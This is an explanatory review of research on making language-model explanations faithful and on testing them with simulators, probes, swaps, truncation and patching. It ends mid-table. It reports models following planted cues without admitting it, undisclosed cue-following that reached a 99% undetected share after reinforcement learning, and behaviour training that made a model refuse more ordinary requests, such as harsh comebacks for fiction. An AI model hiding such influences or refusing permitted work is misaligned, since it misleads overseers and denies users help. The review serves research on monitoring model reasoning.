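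When a cue has changed the answer, the rewriting instructions require the new explanation to argue first for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the model is switching because of the cue. One physics question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model just asserted that answer. Afterwards, it worked out that the force doubles, remarked that the comment seemed physically wrong, and followed the comment anyway. From this explanation, a reader can predict what the model would answer without the cue. But the format came from the rewriting prompt, so we can't infer that, before training, the model also worked out the right answer and then abandoned it.

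### Detecting cues

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, the law section of MMLU-Pro, the inference dataset SNLI and two parts of ETHICS, a set of moral judgements. Each question had two answer options. Most runs used 1,000 training and 2,000 test questions.

Six cues appeared in training: two fake answer keys, two endorsements by named professors, a tick beside an option, and the comment from the physics question. Six others appeared only in testing, including ones where the user claimed to have learned the answer at school, would be fired unless the model could explain it, or had got it from a ouija board. On MMLU, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time, and the test-only cues 16%.

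Since the cues leave most answers unchanged, accuracy would again favour a monitor that never raises an alarm. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which combines recall (the share of influenced answers the monitor catches) with the false-positive rate (the share of uninfluenced answers it flags):

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

A monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 scores √(0.8 × (1 − 0.1)) ≈ 0.85. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0 because its recall is 0. One that always raises an alarm also scores 0, because its false-positive rate is 1.

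Training gpt-oss-120b raised the G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on the other four datasets. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The baseline simulator's score stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the explanations. Qwen3-235B gained 36 points from training and 11 points from a prompt that described the test, without training.

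The gains carried over to the unseen cues and to new subjects. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU, went from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

### Comparison with verbalisation fine-tuning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had already trained a model to mention the cues it used. They looked for questions on which a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the explanation didn't mention it. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning Llama had produced without the cue, so that the edited reasoning cited the cue as the reason for the new answer. They fine-tuned Llama on the edited reasoning, along with ordinary reasoning for questions where the cue had no effect.

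Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the wrong answers that the cues pointed to, as Anthropic had done in its hint experiment. They measured

undetected share = (1 − share of influenced answers that admit the cue) × share of answers the cue influences

Fine-tuning on two cues raised the rate at which the model admitted following the five others from 8% to 43%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 94%, although the reward didn't depend on admissions. Outputs that discussed the cue probably followed it more reliably and so received more reward. Nearly every answer now followed the cue, but only 6% did so without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that had not been fine-tuned first.

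On gpt-oss-120b, Hase and Potts found that verbalisation fine-tuning raised the G-mean by 5 points and their own method raised it by 27. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using a simulator, because the rewriting instructions also differ. The instructions for verbalisation fine-tuning call for minimal edits and sometimes a "succinct and subtle" mention, while Hase and Potts ask for an explicit statement that the answer changed. A simulator predicting the model's answer without the cue will do better with the explicit statement. Giving both methods the same rewritten texts would show how much the scoring adds.

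### Where the gains stop

Simulator accuracy on general questions improved by about 2 points, but only part of that gain came from better explanations. The explanation's contribution, which is the gap between the two simulators, grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 on the justice part of ETHICS. On the commonsense part and on law, the baseline simulator improved too, so the model's answers had become easier to predict even without an explanation. There was no gain on MMLU.

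Another experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. It might explain how it would treat a comment marking the answer, when the changed question instead used a professor as the cue. An explanation can cover only a few of the many factors that a related question might change.

The model can also learn to answer likely follow-up questions in advance. One ETHICS item asked whether a parent could justify not taking a son camping because he knows how to swim, and the changed version said he can't swim. After training, the model added to its explanation of the original answer that being unable to swim wouldn't stop anyone from going either. This made its answer to the changed version predictable but was hardly a reason for the original answer.

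The failure on dissuading cues, which argue against an answer, is harder to understand. For example, a professor might say that the answer is not A, which amounts to saying B when there are only two options. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues. It fitted the training examples perfectly but reached a G-mean of only about 57% on new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts have no explanation for this. I take it as a warning that the success with persuading cues may depend on their form.

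In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to say whether a given edit would change the model's own behaviour, counting a shift of at least 50 percentage points as yes and one of at most 15 as no. The training carried over to a new source of prompts and to planted hints. Training models to write open-ended explanations of the same behaviours gave weaker, mixed results. This fits the experiment with misplaced cues, since judging a named factor is easier than working out which one to name.

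### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When an explanation predicts the wrong answer, a trainer can change either the explanation or the answer. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit choice. One prompt asks the model for a general rule describing how it handles a class of requests, and a separate prompt contains an actual request from that class. The model doesn't see the rule or the response while writing the other, so it can't make them match within one output.

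A consistency function φ(rule, response) gives a high score when the rule fits the response. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, with the loss

L = λ L_behaviour + (1 − λ) L_explanation

Training targets only the rules at λ = 0, only the responses at λ = 1, and both at λ = 0.5. When it targets only one, a penalty keeps the other close to where it started.

This choice mattered in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, which compared their method with changing the behaviour by training a model to ignore cues. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues had the lower undetected share, at 2.5% against 6%. Once reinforcement learning rewarded following the cues, that model learned to follow them again, its explanations almost never disclosed this, and its undetected share reached 99%.

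In Counterfactual Simulation Training, an explanation can only help if the baseline simulator was wrong, which usually means that the cue changed the model's answer. Giving those examples extra weight therefore also unintentionally trains the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate at which cues influenced answers about constant, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that rate.

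### Coins

Pres and colleagues first tested their method on a task where a formula could replace the judge. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The model also learned to state that probability for 50 of the coins, but it saw only flips for the other 50. They then used 40 of the flips-only coins for consistency training and kept the remaining 10 for testing.

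If the model's own flips contain h heads and t tails, a stated probability p scores

φ = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69, and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. Stating the model's true frequency scores best, and exaggerating it to 0.9 scores worse than calling the coin fair.

On the 10 held-out coins, the R² between stated and produced frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model told the true probabilities of the 40 training coins reached 0.62. With ten coins and one run, that difference is too small to be meaningful, but the consistency signal evidently did about as well as the true answers. This is the cleanest result in the paper because vague wording can't raise the score.

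### Rules about refusals

In the second experiment, Llama was asked to describe in two or three sentences what it would and wouldn't write for a given kind of request, such as those involving privacy. To test each of these rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or accept if the rule were true. Gemini also predicted Llama's responses to a fixed set of 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. Pres and colleagues report the second test as a normalised gain, (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

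| Training | Predicted refusals that occurred | Normalised gain | HarmBench failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanation only | 92% | 0.81 | below 15.0% |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

The rise from 36% to 92% and the fall from 15.0% to 0.5% come from different runs. A trainer who wants both has to accept the compromise in the third row.

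The normalised gains are easier to interpret as accuracies. Gemini predicted the untrained model's responses correctly about 73% of the time without the rule and about 71% with it, so the rule slightly lowered accuracy. Explanation training raised accuracy with the rule to about 95%. After behaviour training, Gemini was right 78.5% of the time without the rule and about 72% with it. The responses became more predictable because they moved towards ordinary caution, but the rules remained misleading.

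The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini wrote the test requests from the rules. After explanation training, the rule on existential risk prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and Gemini's request based on it was for the steps to engineer a lethal virus. Almost any safety-trained model would refuse that request, so the test gets easier as the rules narrow to extreme cases.

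The 400 requests don't have that flaw, since they were the same for every model. But if the trained model accepts nearly all of them, Gemini could score well by predicting acceptance every time, even from a rule that names only extreme harms. Reporting the accuracy of always predicting acceptance would show how much the rules improve on that baseline.

### Mentioning cues by habit

A model trained to admit influence may start to admit it even when there was none. Counterfactual Simulation Training discourages this because a false admission leads the simulator to the wrong prediction, and the 3% false-positive rate on SNLI indicates that it worked there. The undetected share used by Turpin and colleagues doesn't penalize false admissions, so a model could bring it to zero by admitting a cue every time.

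In a separate check before reinforcement learning, the model correctly mentioned no cue in 97% of answers that unseen cues hadn't affected. During reinforcement learning, balanced accuracy across influenced and uninfluenced answers rose from 68% to a peak of 77%. It then fell to 57% as the model came to mention cues almost every time. By then the cues determined almost every answer, so most of these mentions were true. But they had also become formulaic, typically noting a hint towards C and no longer giving the answer the model would otherwise have chosen. The model also made similar remarks about nonexistent data when answering some ordinary questions.

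A model could still score well on the G-mean without any sensitivity to its own decision. If answer keys usually change its answer and ouija boards seldom do, it could admit influence only when the cue is an answer key. Computing the G-mean separately for each type of cue would expose this.

There is some evidence that training can teach a model to do more than copy its labels. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels based on its behaviour before training. Its behaviour drifted during training, making some labels out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. If the model had only learned to copy the labels,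 its explanations would have favoured the old behaviour, as they did when the researchers removed the penalty that kept the behaviour from drifting too far.

Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states between runs on the exam questions. Copied states that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty, so the answer and explanation seem to share much of their computation. However, the model never had to find the cue, because it was named in the question.

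### Rules that fit any behaviour

In early runs, Pres and colleagues found their model converging on "be safe" as its rule for everything. Such a vague rule is hard to contradict, but it is equally hard to predict anything from it. They therefore sorted requests into ten distinct categories and asked for concrete criteria. They also scored consistency using eight jurors whose prompts favoured conflicting moral theories, because they expected the jurors to disagree about a vague rule.

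These measures produced specific rules, but some of the rules covered the wrong subject. In one case, the trained model wrote a requested company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over product priorities. Its rule for requests about human control over AI prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. The policy contained neither, so it did not break the rule, and all eight jurors judged it consistent.

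The training data have to include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with almost every request in the same set, so a rule that described refusals precisely scored no better than one that didn't. Consistency rose during training, but the rules still predicted refusals poorly. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests near the boundary between compliance and refusal, which they left for later work.

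### Judges that share the model's blind spots

The eight jurors were all the same Llama model, prompted with different moral theories. All were told to answer "No" if a rule didn't address the request, yet all eight passed the credit-card rule. Varying the moral theory can't correct an error that the underlying model makes under every prompt. The researchers originally wanted jurors to predict responses from the rules, but the predictions varied too little and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead. Asking only whether a response complies made scoring easier but lost predictive meaning, which the researchers call their biggest limitation. The final tests at least used a judge from outside the training loop, Gemini.

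Hase and Potts's method is less exposed to this problem because their simulator must predict an answer that they can check by running the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the simulator also came from a different model family. A reason the simulator can't interpret still won't help it predict the answer, and like the readers in consistency rewards, it may respond to stock phrases such as "I will defer to his judgment". An independent simulator or leakage-adjusted scoring would test whether such phrases affect its predictions.

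### Behaviour moved to fit a bad rule

Behaviour training takes the stated rule as given. Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with requests, along with ordinary instruction-following data, to prevent the model from refusing everything. But the engagement judge excuses any refusal that the stated rule reasonably requires, so it doesn't protect against a rule that forbids too much. The refusal rate for ordinary, non-toxic requests rose from 1% to 10%. A user would notice this increase, though Pres and colleagues call it a small shift.

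One request was for clever but harsh comebacks for a bullied character in a story. After behaviour training, the model refused, calling this harmful even in fiction, and all eight jurors approved. After mixed training, the model still helped but made the comebacks assertive instead of cruel. φ measures only whether the rule and the response fit each other, so neither result is evidence that the rule was good.

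A designer who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore have people write or approve the rules first, and then keep those rules fixed. When the goal is to explain the model's labels, the safer default is to keep its answers fixed and train the explanations. Suppose the model labels statements by looking for the word "not". An accurate explanation lets the designer see what to fix. Training the answers to match a reasonable-sounding explanation may instead hide the shortcut on the training questions and leave it in place elsewhere.

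## Testing whether the agreement is real

Every measure of faithfulness is only a proxy, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes, so a trainer needs several tests with different weaknesses. The easiest tests to run should come first because they often expose a problem early. Controls on a classifier need only saved hidden states, and tests on the text need a second model to read the explanations. Swaps and truncations require more runs of the trained model on edited text. Reversed questions need new test items and many samples, and activation patching needs access to the model's internals.

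### Controls for the classifier

When a consistency head scores well, the trainer should first check the result by fitting a new linear classifier to the frozen model's hidden states. Repeating this check on a model trained without the consistency loss shows what the loss added. All examples built from the same template or question should stay together in either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising the template.

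The labels need checking too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes to predict how a model would react to a planted error in its reasoning. On the same hidden states, their probe was 99.9% accurate with labels from keyword rules, but 75.0% accurate with better labels from a language model. The keyword labels partly reflected the type of planted error, which the probe could recognise.

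Shuffling the pairs at test time takes almost no extra work. Each explanation gets a random label, and the head's accuracy should fall to chance. In Ananthula and Kumarappan's synthetic runs, the accuracy of heads trained on the explanation fell from 100% to between 10% and 13% (chance was 12.5%). They conclude that the heads respond to the explanation's content and haven't memorised templates. But a head that had memorised one label per template would also fall to chance, because nothing can predict labels drawn at random. This control can only detect a head that has access to the shuffled label, for example because the span includes the label token.

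Training on random labels can test for memorisation, but only if the labels are random in the right way. If every example gets its own random label, nothing the classifier memorises will help on new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead gave each word one random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

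| Probe | Real labels | Random label per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise almost any assignment of labels to words.

For explanations, a trainer can give each recurring phrasing a fixed random label. LeanCheck has about 59 phrasings, and GPT-2's hidden states have 768 dimensions. A linear classifier can fit any labelling of 59 points in a space that large, unless the points are arranged unusually. The classifier would therefore probably score close to 100% on this control, which would put the selectivity of LeanCheck's perfect head close to zero.

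Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that Hewitt and Liang's control is unlike real language, because it gives a word the same label every time, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

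A control can also test for one particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B. A trainer who suspects that a head relies on an opening phrase could shuffle labels among explanations that share the phrase.

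Finally, a head that pools over the wrong tokens should fail, as LeanCheck's did, scoring 52%. The most informative wrong span is the end of the input, just before the explanation starts. If a fresh classifier does as well there as on the explanation, the model may have computed the label before writing the explanation, and the explanation's states may only carry it forward.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

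Passing these controls shows that the hidden states contain the label, but the text may still be useless. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measure how much an explanation helps a simulator predict the model's label c, and limit the credit for explanations that give the label away. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a simulator on the model's own labels, sometimes hiding the input x and sometimes the explanation r, so that it can work with either.
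2. For each test example, have it predict c from x and r together, from x alone, and from r alone.
3. Compute the gain, which is 1 if only the prediction from x and r is correct, −1 if only the prediction from x is correct, and 0 otherwise.
4. Call an example leaking if the prediction from r alone is correct. Average the gain separately over leaking and non-leaking examples, then take the plain mean of the two averages.

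Suppose 160 of 200 explanations leak, meaning they reveal the label without the input. Their average gain is 0.15, and the other 40 have an average gain of −0.05. The raw average is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.11. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (0.15 − 0.05)/2 = 0.05. On average, the explanations help the simulator only when they leak.

The adjusted score depends heavily on the smaller group. In a group of 40 examples, an average of −0.05 means a net loss of two correct predictions. A net gain of two instead would double the adjusted score to 0.10, while the raw average would rise only from 0.11 to 0.13. A trainer should therefore report the size of both groups and a confidence interval.

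On commonsense questions, the adjustment changed the ranking:

| Source of the explanation | Simulator's accuracy | Adjusted score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Joint model that explains its chosen answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Model that argues for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |

The joint model's answers were the easiest to predict from the input and explanation, but its adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way.

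"Leaking" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of the literature on surface agreement. The sentence about Los Angeles County leaks because a simulator can guess SUPPORTS from it, even though it gives a real reason. By this definition, about 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. Luck also affects the grouping, because a simulator guessing among three equally common labels will put about a third of uninformative explanations in the leaking group. The non-leaking group contains every explanation that pointed the simulator to a wrong label, which lowers that group's average.

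The researchers also performed the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Of the 214 explanations that the simulator classed as non-leaking, they judged 87 to be leaking. Their example-level gains had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the simulator's. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations are no substitute for simulation, since they followed leakage more closely than they followed the adjusted gain.

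The simulator has to predict the model's label, not the correct one. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the correct label for a related score, partly because their noisy inputs often made the model's own output impossible to predict. That score penalises an explanation that accurately describes a wrong decision.

A high adjusted score still isn't evidence that a model uses its explanation to reach its answer. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, models that explained a given answer scored higher than comparable models that wrote the explanation first. The model trained to justify given answers in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* is a useful test case here too. It learns from an ordinary model's chains of thought, so a test that uses only the text has almost no basis for telling the two models apart. The remaining tests should flag such a model.

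### Swapping and removing the explanation

In a swap test, the trainer keeps the input x, replaces the explanation r with one written for a different label, and records whether the model's own label changes to match. The head's prediction is not a substitute for the model's label, because in the code experiment the heads' predictions matched swapped explanations that described the wrong algorithm.

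The test needs two controls. The first swaps in an explanation from another example with the same label. If this changes 20% of labels, changes to a similar share of labels in the main test may come from the mismatch between explanation and input. The second repeats the swap with the concluding sentences removed from the explanations, in case the model copies its label from them.

A successful swap doesn't show that the model needed the explanation to reach its original label. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can pass from the prompt to the answer, through the explanation or directly. Removing the explanation tests whether the direct route is enough to produce the same label.

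Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked it for an answer each time. They plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the full reasoning, and measured the area above the curve. If the answers match 60% of the time with no reasoning, 70% after a third, 90% after two thirds and 100% at the end, the area is about 0.2. A model that always gives the same answer, however much of the reasoning it sees, scores 0.

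In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, including these five:

| Task | Area after cutting | Area after a mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
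| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so measuring the gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering immediately, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model probably wasn't relying on information encoded in the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues regard each test as ruling out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

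Jia and Mu used a similar method on newer but still small models. They altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The type of error differed between the mathematics and the other tasks, but that doesn't explain the trend, because changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, roughly 16 times as often as on grade-school mathematics. As with the hints, models depended more on their written steps when the task was hard for them.

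When a model recovers from an error planted in its explanation, it may have ignored the written step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Only correcting the mistake suggests that the model uses its explanation, but the two are hard to tell apart. Changing the judge's instructions moved the share of recoveries classed as ignoring the step from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the error had led to a wrong answer, so the share of errors that did is the safer figure to report.

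### The answer line

Corruption tests have a flaw that affects many earlier results. Reasoning often ends with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model may simply copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5 3B worked solutions to 300 grade-school math problems and corrupted the last third of each one. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

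Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Larger models may be less vulnerable, but this comparison covers few of them. The solutions came from the benchmark, so the test measures how models use reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they use their own.

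The sample reasoning in Lanham and colleagues' paper ends by naming the correct option. Cutting off that sentence removes the stated answer along with the last step, so some of the area measured in their truncation test may reflect the model copying the stated answer.

Garcia recommends three checks before interpreting a corruption test. The first is to measure accuracy from the question alone, because if the model does equally well without the reasoning, unchanged accuracy after corruption means little. The second is to find where the text states the answer and repeat the test without that statement. The third is to corrupt every part of the reasoning. On synthetic problems whose solutions never restated the answer, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points, the opposite of the pattern for solutions with an answer line.

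### Reversed questions

Some failures show up only when outputs are compared. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, using questions where the two correct answers had to differ. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, correctly citing the hemispheres. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that the comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

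The researchers sampled 10 responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The accuracies on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that kind, such as those about book length, the share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from 50%.
- The correct answer to the less accurate question went against that bias.

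Suppose a model says yes 9 times out of 10 to a question whose answer is yes, and 8 times out of 10 to the reversed question. Its accuracies are 90% and 20%. The pair counts if the model also leans towards yes on similar questions. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 12.6–14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 6.7–8.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 5.9–7.2% |
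| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 1.8–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.5–2.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

All these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Small differences among the lowest rates also need cautious interpretation. When the researchers drew 100 responses per question for the eight models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. A human check found that about 2% of the pairs in the dataset were ambiguous (interval 0.9% to 4.3%). Ambiguous pairs won't always meet the three conditions, but there are enough of them to account for many of the failures at rates below 1%.

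A model can give inconsistent answers and still explain each one faithfully. It might recall one release date for a film when it reads one question and a different date when it reads the other, then reason from the date it recalled each time. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider rationalisation more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began.

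Passing this test is even weaker evidence that the agreement is real, because a model that answers every question correctly will pass however it writes its explanations. The researchers therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient. The same test works for a fact-checking model, using "Los Angeles County has more people than Cook County" and the reversed statement. If the model supports both, at least one explanation needs investigation.

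### Activation patching

Patching tests whether the hidden states over the explanation affect the label. The trainer runs the model on example A and saves these states. The trainer then runs it on example B, which has a different label, and replaces B's explanation states with A's at one layer. If the model now outputs A's label, the copied states influenced the label.

Ananthula and Kumarappan did this for 64 pairs in a two-layer model. The table gives the share of outputs that switched to A's label when they replaced the states after the first layer. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts:

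| Consistency loss applied to | Switched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 64 (31%) | 21–43% |
| Explanation | 57 of 64 (89%) | 79–95% |
| Full sequence | 48 of 64 (75%) | 63–84% |
| Earlier tokens | 47 of 64 (73%) | 62–83% |

The difference between the baseline and the other models is too large to attribute to the choice of pairs. But the researchers trained each version only once, and the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. That variation could be large, since one of their other baselines always followed a swapped explanation while this type never did.

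The 31% is informative compared with the 0% for swapped wording. The copied states were also computed from A's input, so they probably carried information about the label that wasn't in the words. A trainer can test this by running the same explanation after two different inputs and copying the states from one run to the other. Since the wording is the same in both runs, any effect must come from something else.

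Patching the explanation's states after the second and final layer changed nothing in any version. The architecture guarantees this, because those states can affect the label's token only through attention in later layers, and there are none. The result is a useful check that the patching code works, but it also shows a weakness of the consistency head, which reads exactly these final states. When the explanation is supplied, they have no effect on the label. A head can therefore be perfectly accurate on states that the model doesn't use to choose its label, even if earlier states at the same positions do matter.

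The LeanCheck results are less clear. The researchers copied states in 100 examples and measured the change in the score for the intended label. They measured it once for the model's own label and once for the head:

| Version | Effect on the model's label | Effect on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Head on the explanation | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| Head on the full sequence | 9.2 | 7.9 |
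| Head on the wrong span | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The head reads the explanation's states, so it will naturally react when someone replaces them. LeanCheck emphasises that replacing them moved the head by 11.6, but copying in the states of random tokens also moved it by about 7.1. On the model's own label, training with the head on the explanation had no more effect than the next-token loss alone, and the wrong-span control had the largest effect in the table. LeanCheck also gives no standard errors, so it provides no good evidence that the consistency loss made the label depend more on the explanation.

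Jia and Mu similarly found that their probes could predict whether Gemma would follow a planted error, but adding a probe's direction to the hidden states didn't change Gemma's behavior at any layer or strength they tested. Using eight directions at once changed its behavior in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. The steering may have been too crude.

### What the FEVER scores measure

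All these tests depend on which tokens the researcher selects. Ananthula and Kumarappan's FEVER experiment shows how easily that choice can change the meaning of a score. It had no explanations. Each sequence contained the evidence, the statement, a separator and the label, in that order. The researchers trained a small four-layer model from scratch and also fine-tuned GPT-2:

| Tokens the head pools | Small model's head | Small model's own label | GPT-2's head |
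|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.0% | 97.2% | 83.6% |
| Statement | 98.4% | 96.6% | 83.7% |
| Evidence | 44.0% | 81.2% | 44.1% |

The evidence comes before the statement, so in a model that reads from left to right, the evidence's hidden states can't depend on the statement. The evidence head has to predict whether the evidence supports a statement it has no access to, and 44% is about what we might expect. The statement's hidden states can depend on the evidence, so a head on those tokens could be using the evidence to classify the statement. That makes it a better test of whether the model uses the evidence than the evidence head, which the paper prefers because it attributes the high scores to shortcuts in the statement's text.

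The paper's swap test has the same problem. GPT-2's evidence head never receives the statement, so changing the statement can't affect its prediction. The head followed the new label 46.2% of the time when the researchers changed both the evidence and the statement, and 45.8% of the time when they changed only the evidence. They take the similar rates as confirmation that the head uses the evidence, but the rates would be similar even if it didn't.

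The small model's 98% to 99% is implausible for a different reason. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on FEVER statements without evidence. It reached 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always guessing one label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, reached 61.5% from the statement alone and 88.9% with the evidence. A four-layer model trained from scratch on 50,000 examples is very unlikely to beat RoBERTa's 88.9% by about ten points. GPT-2's 84% is within the published range.

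The most likely explanation for the results from the small model's head is that its span included the label token. The name "full sequence" implies that this span did. The statement span could easily have included the label by mistake, because the paper uses "claim" for both the FEVER statement and the label. A leaked label would also explain why the full-sequence head followed the new label 98.2% of the time when only the evidence changed, compared with 34.4% for GPT-2's head.

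A label in the span can't explain why 97% of the small model's own labels were correct, because a left-to-right model has to predict the label before that token becomes available. Some other leak may have contributed, such as attention to later tokens or the same statements appearing in the training and test sets. Printing the tokens in each span, testing the attention mask and removing repeated statements would check all three possibilities.

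A test of whether a model uses evidence needs statements whose wording doesn't predict the label. In FEVER's training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in statements labeled REFUTES. Schuster and colleagues removed such clues by writing a contrary version of each statement and its evidence. For example, they wrote "Tim Roth is an American actor" and altered the evidence to call him American. They then paired each statement with both pieces of evidence, so that it was true with one and false with the other. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary two-label test to 58.3% on the new pairs. A model that explains its labels should be given the same test, with a check that its explanation changes when the evidence does.

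### An audit of one model

Consider an invented fact-checking model that writes an explanation and then outputs SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Its developer trained it with a consistency loss. It labels 90% of 400 test statements correctly, and both labels are equally common. An audit produces these results:

| Test | Result | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
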